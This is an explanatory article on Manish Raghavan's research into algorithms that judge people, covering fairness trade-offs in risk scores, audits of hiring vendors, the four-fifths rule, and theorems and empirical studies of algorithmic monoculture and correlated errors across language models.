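# Manish Raghavan on algorithmic monoculture and correlated failures

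## Who is Manish Raghavan, and what has he found about algorithms that judge people?

Manish Raghavan is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies what happens when algorithms judge people. Many of his papers deal with screening algorithms, software that scores or ranks applicants for a job, loan or similar opportunity. He has also modelled how people change their effort to suit the rule that scores them, and since 2021 he has studied the effects of many organisations using the same algorithm. The earlier research mostly considers one decision-maker at a time, such as a court reading a risk score or a committee drawing up a shortlist, and it makes the later papers easier to understand.

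Raghavan did his doctorate at Cornell University from 2016 to 2021 under the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, his most frequent co-author, then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. He joined MIT in 2022, with a joint post in the Sloan School of Management and the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS). His thesis won the 2021 Doctoral Dissertation Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), according to ACM (2022), and was published as *The Societal Impacts of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences made him an AI2050 Early Career Fellow in October 2026, according to his MIT Sloan faculty page, *Manish Raghavan*.

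### Scores and shortlists

One of Raghavan's early results grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Critics of the report replied that defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate, whatever their race. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that, except in two special cases, no scoring method can both balance its errors between groups and give scores that mean the same thing for each group.

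The theorem concerns scores that stand for probabilities. Positives are the people who have the property being predicted (in the COMPAS case, those whom police will arrest again), and negatives are everyone else. Calibration within groups means that in each group, 60% of the people who score 0.6, for example, are positives. Balance for the positive class means that positives receive the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for negatives. Each condition seems modest. Without calibration, a judge has reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Without balance for the negative class, people who will not be arrested again receive higher scores on average in one group than in the other.

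A few lines of algebra show the conflict. Let m be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are positives. Let g be the average score among its positives and d the average among its negatives. Calibration forces the average score across the whole group to equal m. That average is also mg + (1 − m)d, and setting the two equal gives

m(1 − g) = (1 − m)d

or, after dividing through, d = (1 − g) × m/(1 − m). Now require the same g and the same d in two groups with different base rates. Since m/(1 − m) differs between them, d can match only if 1 − g is zero, and then d is zero too: every positive scores 1, every negative scores 0, and prediction is perfect. If prediction is not perfect, the base rates have to be equal.

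If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and people who will reoffend average a score of 0.7 in both, then calibration requires people who won't reoffend to average 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. People who will never reoffend therefore score four times as high, on average, if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. Their average can be lowered to 0.075 to match the other group, but calibration then raises the average for people in the higher-rate group who will reoffend to 0.925. The other group's stays at 0.7, so the imbalance moves to the people who will reoffend.

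Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can almost meet all three conditions only if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software. The researchers did not recommend which condition to give up. Someone who cares most about error rates can drop calibration, as Moritz Hardt and colleagues did in concurrent work on yes-or-no predictions, and then satisfy both kinds of balance. The theorem also takes the labels as given. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, this distorts the base rates and every score, whichever of the three conditions is given up.

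The scorer in that theorem knows the true odds for every type of person. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) studied evaluators who get the odds wrong. In their model, a committee picks finalists to interview from a majority group and a minority group of equal or smaller size. Potential has the same distribution in both groups, but the committee divides every minority candidate's potential by some number greater than one before ranking the candidates. The Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002 for head-coach searches, requires at least one finalist to be a minority candidate. Critics worry that the rule replaces a stronger candidate with a weaker one, and Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when the replacement raises the finalists' total potential.

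The extreme case is easy to follow. Suppose the committee ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate and picks two. Left alone, it interviews the majority's best and second-best. Under the rule it interviews the majority's best and the minority's best. So everything turns on whether the best of a small pool beats the runner-up of a big one. The model gives potential a power-law distribution, in which a few people far outstrip the rest, as with scientists' citation counts: the chance of exceeding t is t^−(1+δ), and a smaller δ means a wider gap between the stars and everybody else. If the minority pool is α times the size of the majority pool, and both are large, the rule raises expected quality exactly when

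α > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1 + δ).

The threshold is 25% at δ = 1 and about 7% at δ = 0.1. It is lower at δ = 0.1 because the runner-up trails the winner by so much that the top member of even a tiny pool does better on average than the runner-up.

When bias is milder, the rule helps only if the bias exceeds some threshold, and for certain combinations of α and δ no level is enough. With a minority pool of 0.3 and a committee that divides minority candidates' potential by ten, the rule helps at δ = 1 but hurts at δ = 0.5, because candidates then differ so much that even a badly biased committee is unlikely to misrank them. The model leaves out all other error in the committee's estimates and stops at the shortlist, before anyone is hired. Within those limits, it shows that reserving a place need not lower quality. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) extends the model to repeated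 hiring, where a panel's bias may change as it sees how able the candidates are.

### What people do and what they want

Companies that run online platforms have to infer what their users want. They usually do this from behaviour, assuming that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

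Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective one, and counts only the reflective self's benefit. While the reflective self remains interested, each item is worth v on average, and it costs W, the value of doing something else. Interest survives each item with probability q. Separately, each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, and a hooked user moves on to the next item without stopping to think. The authors call p the content's "moreishness". A session therefore has a useful stretch, with an expected length of 1/(1 − q) items, and then a wasted stretch, with an expected length of p/(1 − p). Adding the two up, for anyone who visits at all:

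expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

With W = 1, v = 2, q = 0.8 and no moreishness (p = 0), the user sees five items on average and gains 5. At p = 0.5 the average session grows to six items and the gain falls to 4. At p = 0.8 the user sees nine items and gains 1, and at p = 5/6 the user sees ten and gains nothing. Above that, the reflective self foresees the loss and stays away, so a company that tracked only session length would see it rise until users left and it dropped to zero.

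More engagement can be good for users. Raising v or q makes sessions longer or better and leaves the user better off. Moreish content may also be content that the reflective self values more, in which case session length and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. A company that sees only session length cannot tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company sincerely wants its users to be happy, so the harm in the model comes from misreading people, not from greed. The result is theoretical, with no measurements of a real platform, and a critic could fairly ask why the impulsive self's enjoyment should count for nothing.

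The same three authors and the economist Jens Ludwig took up the general point in "The Inversion Problem", an article that Raghavan dates to December 2023 in *Publications*. Its thesis, stated in the subtitle, is that algorithms should infer mental state and not just predict behaviour. Both papers treat behaviour as evidence about what people want, and a designer has to interpret that evidence before optimising anything.

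### The hiring vendors

Employers face a version of this difficulty, because nobody can measure a "good employee" directly and software has to learn from whatever records exist. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and Karen Levy examined the companies that sell such software. The researchers had no access to the models or to applicants' data, so they read what the companies chose to publish. They presented the study at a conference in January 2020.

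They began with the 300 best-funded start-ups listed under "recruiting" on Crunchbase, a database of companies, and added 22 firms from two reports on the industry. From these 322, they removed 39 with no English-language website, then firms such as job boards that did not assess candidates at the screening stage, which left 45. They also removed 22 that used no obvious predictive technology or offered no explicit assessment, and five that disclosed too little to classify. Most of the 18 remaining vendors had 50 employees or fewer. In April 2019 the team followed every internal link on the 18 websites, downloaded the white papers and watched the webinars. They did not ask for product demonstrations, because they wanted to know what any member of the public could find out.

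Eleven of the vendors used questionnaires, six used games and six analysed video interviews, with some overlap. Eight built their tests from data on the client's own past and present employees. Because a company has no data on how the people it rejected would have performed, the model learns to look for people like those it hired. Performance reviews, a common measure of success, can also be biased. Vendors and their advocates reply that ordinary hiring has the same faults, often worse, and Raghavan and colleagues grant that better alternatives are hard to name.

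Thirteen of the 18 companies' websites offered no information on validity, meaning evidence that a score helps predict job performance. Two companies only claimed to have validated their tests, one gave some description of its validation, and pymetrics provided a small case study. Only Good&Co published several studies, and those covered the product's personality testing, not the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit".

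Vendors said more about bias, though much of it was vague. Fifteen mentioned it, including PredictiveHire, which wrote that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Seven discussed legal compliance or "adverse impact", the legal term for a selection practice that disproportionately disadvantages one group, and three of those named the four-fifths rule. This rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, compares the rates at which a test selects members of different groups and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 74%, which is below the threshold. Every vendor in the sample that made a concrete claim about removing bias meant equality of outcomes in this sense.

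Vendors usually built a model and compared its selection rates across groups. If the gap was too wide, they removed or downweighted the inputs that correlated most with race or sex, then rebuilt and retested the model until the gap closed. Ranking applicants within their own group and taking the top tenth of each would be simpler and, in theory, lose less information, but Congress outlawed that practice in 1991. The vendors' workaround used race and sex while building the model but not when scoring applicants.

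The effort has a legal reason: under the 1978 guidelines, an employer doesn't have to show that a test is valid unless it has an adverse impact. If a model passes the four-fifths rule before it is used, the employer can therefore treat validation as a business decision. The practice also has some merit. An employer can lose a discrimination case if an equally good test with a smaller disparity was available, and software makes it easy to search for one. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that employers may eventually be legally expected to do so.

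Outsiders could check almost nothing that would settle whether the products worked. They could not see how well scores predicted performance, whether the people in the test data resembled later applicants, or whether a test ranked candidates from one group less accurately than candidates from another, a fault that equal selection rates can hide. Some vendors could not have checked everything themselves, because they bought their facial-analysis software from outside firms and lacked the means to audit it. A vendor may also do careful work that it never publishes, so missing information on its website is only weak evidence that the work wasn't done. The findings describe April 2019 and don't cover newer tools that write free-form text about candidates. Raghavan took the complaint about secrecy to lawmakers in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*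 (2020), when the city was considering a bill on hiring algorithms.

The vendor study described the four-fifths rule as the rule of thumb for deciding when someone can bring a case. Raghavan was much more critical of it in a later paper with Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out that it has never been a rule of law. Federal agencies devised it to decide where to direct their attention, and courts treat a ratio below 80% as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal claim that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group.

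The four-fifths rule is also a poor statistic. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio as one that hires three of ten men and two of ten women, yet at the smaller firm, hiring one more woman in place of a man would reverse the disparity. Highly selective employers fail easily. Hiring 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants breaks the rule, while hiring 90% and 73% passes. The rule also applies to yes-or-no decisions, whereas most screening algorithms produce a score. A vendor can pick a cut-off at which selection rates match even though the ranking above it favours one group. If interviewers then work down the ranking, the other group is still at a disadvantage, even though the algorithm passed the test.

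Better statistical tests fix some of these problems. Raghavan and Kim object more strongly to using any such test as a design target. Raghavan had said earlier, in the ACM interview, that "in spirit, discrimination law is not meant to be automated." A court looks back at how a practice affected real applicants, and a low ratio gives it a reason to ask why. If a developer tunes a model until the ratio passes, the court loses that reason, though the cause of the gap may remain. Raghavan and Kim also want regulators to require developers to use information that courts lack, such as how the people in the training data performed.

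Both of them appeared before the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, at its public hearing on AI and automated systems on 31 January 2023. Raghavan lists his testimony in *Other Writing*. Two weeks later, the lawyer Christine Webber named them both in her article *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule* (2023). The EEOC repeated in guidance that year that the four-fifths ratio is only a rule of thumb and no substitute for a test of statistical significance.

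Raghavan objects to vendors who measure one convenient thing, but he does not oppose hiring software itself. In *Algorithms and AI for a better world*, a profile from MIT EECS, he says that past hiring practices were hardly worth preserving and that AI systems are sometimes easier to observe and measure than people.

### One vendor, many employers

Some of the 18 vendors sold pre-built tests, which they had developed on data from many clients and offered to new ones with little or no change. This makes sense for a small company with too few employees to train a model on. But an applicant who does badly on the test for one job may face the same test and get the same result at the next company. Even a thorough audit of a single employer would miss this.

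In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, while in a polyculture they use different algorithms or their own judgment. The two can have very different effects even when every individual decision is equally accurate, because of correlated errors, which are mistakes that different decision-makers or models tend to make on the same cases. Suppose five employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain well-qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 400. If they all follow the result of the same test, the chance is 3 in 10.

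Employers who share a test may not make all the same errors, and the test may be better than the judgment it replaces, in which case fewer applicants would be wrongly rejected. But Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that the loss of variety from sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment.

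## How can a more accurate shared algorithm make decisions worse?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a model of hiring to show that a shared algorithm doesn't always improve decisions, even when it is more accurate than its users' own judgment and no sudden shock occurs. The usual worry about algorithmic monoculture is that a shared algorithm will work well until conditions change, then fail everyone at once. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every farmer plants the same crop.

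In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms can't see each candidate's true value, so they rely on rankings that contain errors. Each firm can produce its own ranking, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a vendor that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate, and the vendor's is more accurate than either. The firms hire in random order. The first hires the top candidate on the ranking it chose, and the second hires the top remaining candidate on the ranking it chose. Candidates always accept. If both firms use the vendor, the second firm hires the vendor's second-ranked candidate.

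Social welfare in this model is the total value of the two people hired. A firm has a dominant strategy if one choice is best for it whatever the other firm does. The firms are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so if both have a dominant strategy and follow it, they reach an equilibrium. That equilibrium may not give the highest social welfare.

Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a better hiring algorithm can leave firms worse off when they all adopt it, much as a new road can slow every driver. Dietrich Braess described the traffic case, the best-known example of this effect, in 1968 (Nagurney and Nagurney, *The Braess Paradox*, 2020). A standard version appears in *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a web page from HEGL, a mathematics lab in Heidelberg. In it, 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route combines a wide road that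 always takes 45 minutes with a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, and each spends 65 minutes. Then someone builds an instant shortcut that links the two narrow roads. Everyone takes it, so all 4,000 cars use both narrow roads and the trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes, so nobody does.

### A small example

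A case with three candidates is enough to show the effect. The case itself is not in the paper, but the figures follow from its formulas. Kleinberg and Raghavan's most tractable description of error, the Mallows model, counts how many pairs of candidates a ranking puts in the wrong order. With accuracy φ, each additional wrong pair makes a ranking φ times less likely:

Pr[ranking] = φ^(−number of wrong pairs) / Z

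where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the accuracy is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the vendor's. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's does so 60% of the time. The figures below give the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over which firm goes first.

| | Competitor ranks privately | Competitor uses the vendor |
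|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks privately | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 1.282 | 1.239 |

In each column the bottom number is larger, so each firm does better using the vendor whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it and get 1.239 each, slightly less than the 1.241 each would get if the vendor didn't exist. Total welfare is 2.478 when both use the vendor, 2.483 when neither does, and 2.509 when exactly one does.

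The loss falls entirely on the firm that hires second. The better ranking raises the expected value of the first firm's hire from 1.429 to 1.478, but the second firm's falls from 1.054 to 1.000, slightly more than the first firm gains. About half of that drop occurs because the first firm, with a more accurate ranking, is more likely to have taken the best candidate already. The other half occurs because the second firm no longer uses its own ranking. When the vendor underrates a candidate, the second firm now repeats the mistake, which it might have avoided with a separate ranking. The best of the three candidates goes without a job 12.4% of the time if both firms use the vendor and 11.6% if neither does.

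Neither firm could easily discover the problem from its own records. A firm that tested the vendor's ranking against its own would find that the vendor's was better. A firm that dropped the vendor as an experiment would see its hires get worse, from 1.239 to 1.227, because its competitor would still be using the better ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the related point that the harm can persist at a low level with no disruption to draw attention to it.

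This trap occurs only in a narrow range of accuracies. If the private rankings have an accuracy of 2, the vendor's must be between about 2.14 and 2.22. Between 2 and about 2.14, a firm whose competitor already uses the vendor does better with its own ranking, so it is an equilibrium for one firm to use the vendor and the other to use its own ranking. Above about 2.22, sharing the vendor's ranking gives better results than using two private rankings.

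### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a trap exists for any level of private accuracy, provided that the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. They call one of these a preference for the first position. Draw two independent rankings, π and σ, of equal accuracy, and look only at the cases where they disagree about who is best. The candidate at the top of π must still be worth more, on average, than the candidate in second place on π:

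E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

If two rankings name different people as the best, at least one of them is wrong, which is a reason to doubt both.

The condition matters because it holds exactly when the firm going second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one. Suppose the other firm has hired σ₁. With the shared ranking, the second firm gets σ₂. With its own ranking, it gets π₁ if that person is still free, and π₂ if not. When the two rankings agree about the top candidate, π₂ and σ₂ are equally good on average, so independence makes no difference. When they disagree, the firm gets π₁ instead of a candidate who is on average only as good as π₂, and under the condition that is an improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has two posts to fill. Under the condition, the committee should hire one person and meet again the next day to rank the remaining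 candidates from scratch, rather than hire its top two after a single meeting.

The other condition is a preference for weaker competition, meaning that a firm that hires second does better, on average, when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. This usually holds because a less accurate competitor is more likely to pass over the best candidate, though Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed an artificial exception.

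By the theorem, if both conditions hold, then for any accuracy of the firms' private evaluations, there is some higher accuracy for the shared algorithm at which each firm does strictly better by using it, whatever the other firm does, but social welfare would be higher if neither used it.

The proof uses only four quantities. V(S, P) is a firm's expected utility when it uses the shared algorithm and its competitor ranks privately. V(S, S), V(P, S) and V(P, P) cover the other three combinations, with the firm's own method listed first.

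If the competitor ranks privately, the shared algorithm is always the better choice. It is more accurate, and there is no shared error because the competitor isn't using it. So V(S, P) > V(P, P).

If the competitor uses the algorithm, a firm's better choice depends on how accurate the algorithm is. When the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a private ranking, the firm is indifferent if it goes first but prefers independence if it goes second, by the preference for the first position, so V(P, S) > V(S, S). When the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm would rather share it. Both values change continuously with the algorithm's accuracy, so they must be equal at some accuracy in between.

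At that crossing point, a firm gets the same from sharing as it would from ranking privately against a competitor that uses the algorithm. But a firm that ranks privately would be better off if its competitor did too, by the preference for weaker competition. Putting these together, V(P, P) > V(P, S) = V(S, S). Raising the accuracy very slightly beyond the crossing makes sharing strictly better than ranking privately, and a small enough step cannot close the gap above it:

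V(P, P) > V(S, S) > V(P, S)

In the small example, these are 1.241, 1.239 and 1.227.

### Where the effect appears and where it doesn't

Whether a real market meets the conditions depends on what kind of errors people and algorithms make. Under the Mallows model, the conditions always hold, whatever the candidates are worth. But the model ignores how much the candidates differ in merit, so an evaluator is as likely to swap an outstanding candidate with a mediocre one as to swap two of nearly equal merit. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise caution about the size of the losses the model implies.

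A more natural model adds random noise to each candidate's true value and sorts the candidates by the result. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, with three candidates, the conditions hold for bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and for Laplacian noise, which has a sharper peak and produces more extreme errors. The conditions can fail with larger pools. In a simulation with 15 candidates and Laplacian noise, they found that a firm hiring second can do better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

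The effect vanishes in Plackett-Luce, another standard model of rankings. It fills each place on the list by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, with better candidates holding more tickets. A fresh lottery among everyone except the winner decides second place, which is what a second opinion would provide. An independent ranking therefore adds nothing, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking it can get. Readers can check the conditions by simulation for a particular noise model and pool of candidates, but Kleinberg and Raghavan used no hiring data, so their paper doesn't show which model is closest to real screening.

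The effect is small in most of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. With two firms, three candidates and Gaussian noise, welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm than when neither does. With three firms and four candidates, under the Mallows model with accuracies of 2 and 1.75, each firm gets about 0.551 if all of them share the algorithm and 0.552 if none do. Kleinberg and Raghavan did not prove that the effect always exists with more than two firms.

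With more firms, the best mix of rankings also becomes hard to predict. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed the best choices for five firms that take turns, in a fixed and known order, hiring from six candidates. When the algorithm is more accurate than the private rankings, the first firm should always use it. For the other four firms, each of the 16 possible combinations of algorithm and private ranking is optimal at some pair of accuracies for the two methods. A firm may do best to use the algorithm even when the firm just before it used a private ranking.

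### How large can the loss be?

Economists and computer scientists often measure this kind of loss by the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable social welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that no welfare is lost by letting everyone choose for themselves. In the small example, the best total is 2.509 and the only equilibrium gives 2.478, so the price of anarchy is about 1.01.

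The 2021 paper left open how high the price of anarchy could go. In 2025 Robert Kleinberg, Erald Sinanaj and Éva Tardos studied a more general game, in which any number of firms choose from a menu of private and shared rankings, and proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2. Even the worst equilibrium therefore yields at least half of the best achievable welfare. The theorem assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every ranking on the menu is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. The Mallows, Gaussian and Laplacian rankings of the 2021 paper all meet the second condition.

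The proof compares the best outcome with an equilibrium, with firms hiring in the same order in both. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, either a competitor has already hired the person the firm hires in the best outcome, or that person is still available. One of these two groups of people must account for at least half of the best outcome's value.

If at least half of the best total value comes from people whom competitors have already hired, the equilibrium includes that value too, and the other hires can't reduce it because nobody's value is negative. If at least half comes from people who are still available, each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best outcome. The firm may then hire someone whom that ranking places even higher, but because the rankings are right more often than wrong, that person is at least as good on average. No firm gains by switching in an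 equilibrium, so the firms must already be doing at least that well. In both cases the equilibrium reaches at least half of the best total.

No bound below 2 would hold for every case. In one example, many firms hire from an enormous pool in which one candidate is worth 1, another slightly less, and everyone else nothing. Each firm can use either of two shared rankings. The "star" ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders the rest at random. The "shortlist" ranking always places both good candidates within the first n positions, where n is the number of firms, but in random places. If every firm uses the shortlist, they hire both good candidates, for a total of nearly 2. If every firm uses the star ranking, they hire the best candidate and almost certainly nobody else of value, for a total of about 1. A firm that switches from the star ranking to the shortlist on its own gains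 nothing, so every firm using the star ranking is an equilibrium. Firms also share a ranking in the better outcome, so the factor of 2 reflects a failure to coordinate as well as the harm from sharing.

The bound of 2 depends on the assumption that rankings are not systematically wrong. Without that assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If the bias is mild, so that the right order of any pair is always at least 90% as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises only to about 2.23.

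Raghavan now treats the danger as limited. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe the 2021 result as a "modest gap" that appears only under particular conditions. They also argue from the bound that sharing can do only modest harm as long as firms are free to refuse it. The losses computed so far for more ordinary pools of candidates are a few per cent or less, although a very unusual pool can produce a large loss, close to half of all value. The freedom to refuse matters more, since Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found a much larger gap in a model of many firms that cannot refuse.

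Firms may also keep the shared algorithm but not always interview its highest scorers. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, modelled firms that all see the same scores and can each interview a limited number of people. If every firm interviews the highest scorers, they make offers to the same few candidates and many posts stay empty. In equilibrium, firms spread their interviews across more candidates. A firm might interview the top tenth and the third tenth but skip the second to avoid competition. With many firms and few interviews each, the price of anarchy approaches 1, meaning that firms acting independently hire almost as many people in total as they could by coordinating. The model counts hires and ignores their quality, so this result does not contradict the 2021 theorem. The result also depends on firms knowing how many competitors are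 interviewing each candidate. Baek and colleagues calculate that a firm could need hundreds of past cases to work this out, and they recommend that hiring platforms publish the information.

The bound of 2 does not cover employees who cost more than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows for such employees, because a candidate's value can be negative after wages and firms have to hire someone. In the small example, if each firm pays 1.24 in wages, the rankings and the firms' choices stay the same, but the total falls by 2.48. It is then 0.003 if neither firm uses the vendor and −0.002 if both do. The best outcome, with one firm using each kind of ranking, is 0.029, so the equilibrium turns a possible gain into a loss, and a ratio between the two is not meaningful. Percentages can also mislead. The 4% loss comes from a case in which Kleinberg and Raghavan centred the candidates'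 values on zero, which keeps total welfare low and makes any given gap look larger. In the small example, sharing reduces welfare by 0.2% when the candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and by 1.1% when they are worth 1, 0 and −1, though the rankings and the gap are the same.

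## Do AI models make the same mistakes, and does competition push their users apart?

Two employers that use different algorithms may still mistakenly reject the same people if their software learned from the same data or their vendors started from the same base model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore widened the term "monoculture" to cover similar systems as well as identical ones. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that decision-makers whose systems share parts will fail the same people more often.

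They also proposed a way to measure outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same bad result from every decision-maker. The measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors are unrelated, both will reject the same 1%. If both actually reject the same 3%, the measure is 3. Without dividing by the expected share, inaccurate systems would look homogeneous just because they fail often.

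To test the hypothesis, Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on German credit records and US census records. The models in each set learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of equal size. Sharing records generally raised measured homogenization but barely changed error rates, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Homogenization was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, shared fewer failures than models trained only on the photographs. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the smaller collection.

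Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when a firm that has only the shared data can get a different model by retraining with new random settings. Retraining helps if a mistake came from random choices during training, but not if the data lacked the information needed to avoid it. For example, if a qualified group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 records misses the group entirely 37% of the time. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group. Cutting the chance of missing the group to 1% takes about 4,600 records.

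### How often language models fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of several hundred language models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. They counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models agree on right answers.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
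|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. An organisation that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The models' training data may have contained some of the answers.

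Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job. In another simulation, each firm had one job to fill. The strongest applicants' chances of finding a job were lowest when every firm used the same model. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy made up for the loss of variety.

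Correlated errors also make it less useful to ask several models and take the most common answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

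The vote beat 11 of the 15 models. But if each model's errors had fallen at random across the questions, a vote among models this accurate would have been right about 98% of the time. Copies of a single model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The models in the Colombian test may have missed the same questions partly because of how the questions were written. Some of the hardest depended on a document that the researchers had not supplied or on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data, and one had a faulty answer option.

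### How much of the agreement is monoculture?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that a measure of excess agreement is meaningful only once the analyst has decided how much agreement to expect. Suppose two models each answer 75% of the questions on a test correctly. If their errors fell at random, both would be wrong on about 6% of the questions. Now suppose that half the questions are easy enough that both models always get them right, and that each model has an independent 50% chance of getting each remaining question right. Both will then be wrong on 12.5% of the test, twice the rate for random errors, even though the only link between their errors is the difficulty of the questions.

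Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, this time accounting for the estimated difficulty of each question and answer option. Much of the apparent correlation between models' errors vanished, and some correlations became slightly negative. Garg worked on both papers, so the reanalysis is partly a revision of his own work.

The correction can also hide real monoculture, because the analyst has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails the same questions for a shared reason, those questions just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, but the correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

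They recommend trying several reasonable baselines on a varied set of models. Their own checks suggest that the Hugging Face data contain some monoculture, since the models cluster by who built them rather than by which subjects they are good at. The HELM data are inconclusive because the models in them may be too similar.

Shared failures do the same damage whatever their cause, whether to an applicant whom every employer rejects or to someone who relies on a vote of 15 models. The right remedy does depend on the cause. Switching models can correct one model's quirk, but it won't help with a question that no model has the information to answer.

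### When it pays to be different

Writers, designers and advertisers have a reason to avoid matching their competitors, whereas a lawyer loses nothing by giving the same correct answer as another lawyer. Yet many studies have found that people who use generative AI produce more similar work. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that this similarity is unlikely to last in markets that reward novelty.

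His running example is Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. An answer scores only if nobody else gives it. For a fish beginning with S, "salmon" is valid but risky, so "snapper" may be a better choice. If one player is secretly using ChatGPT, a second player who also uses it may get the same answers.

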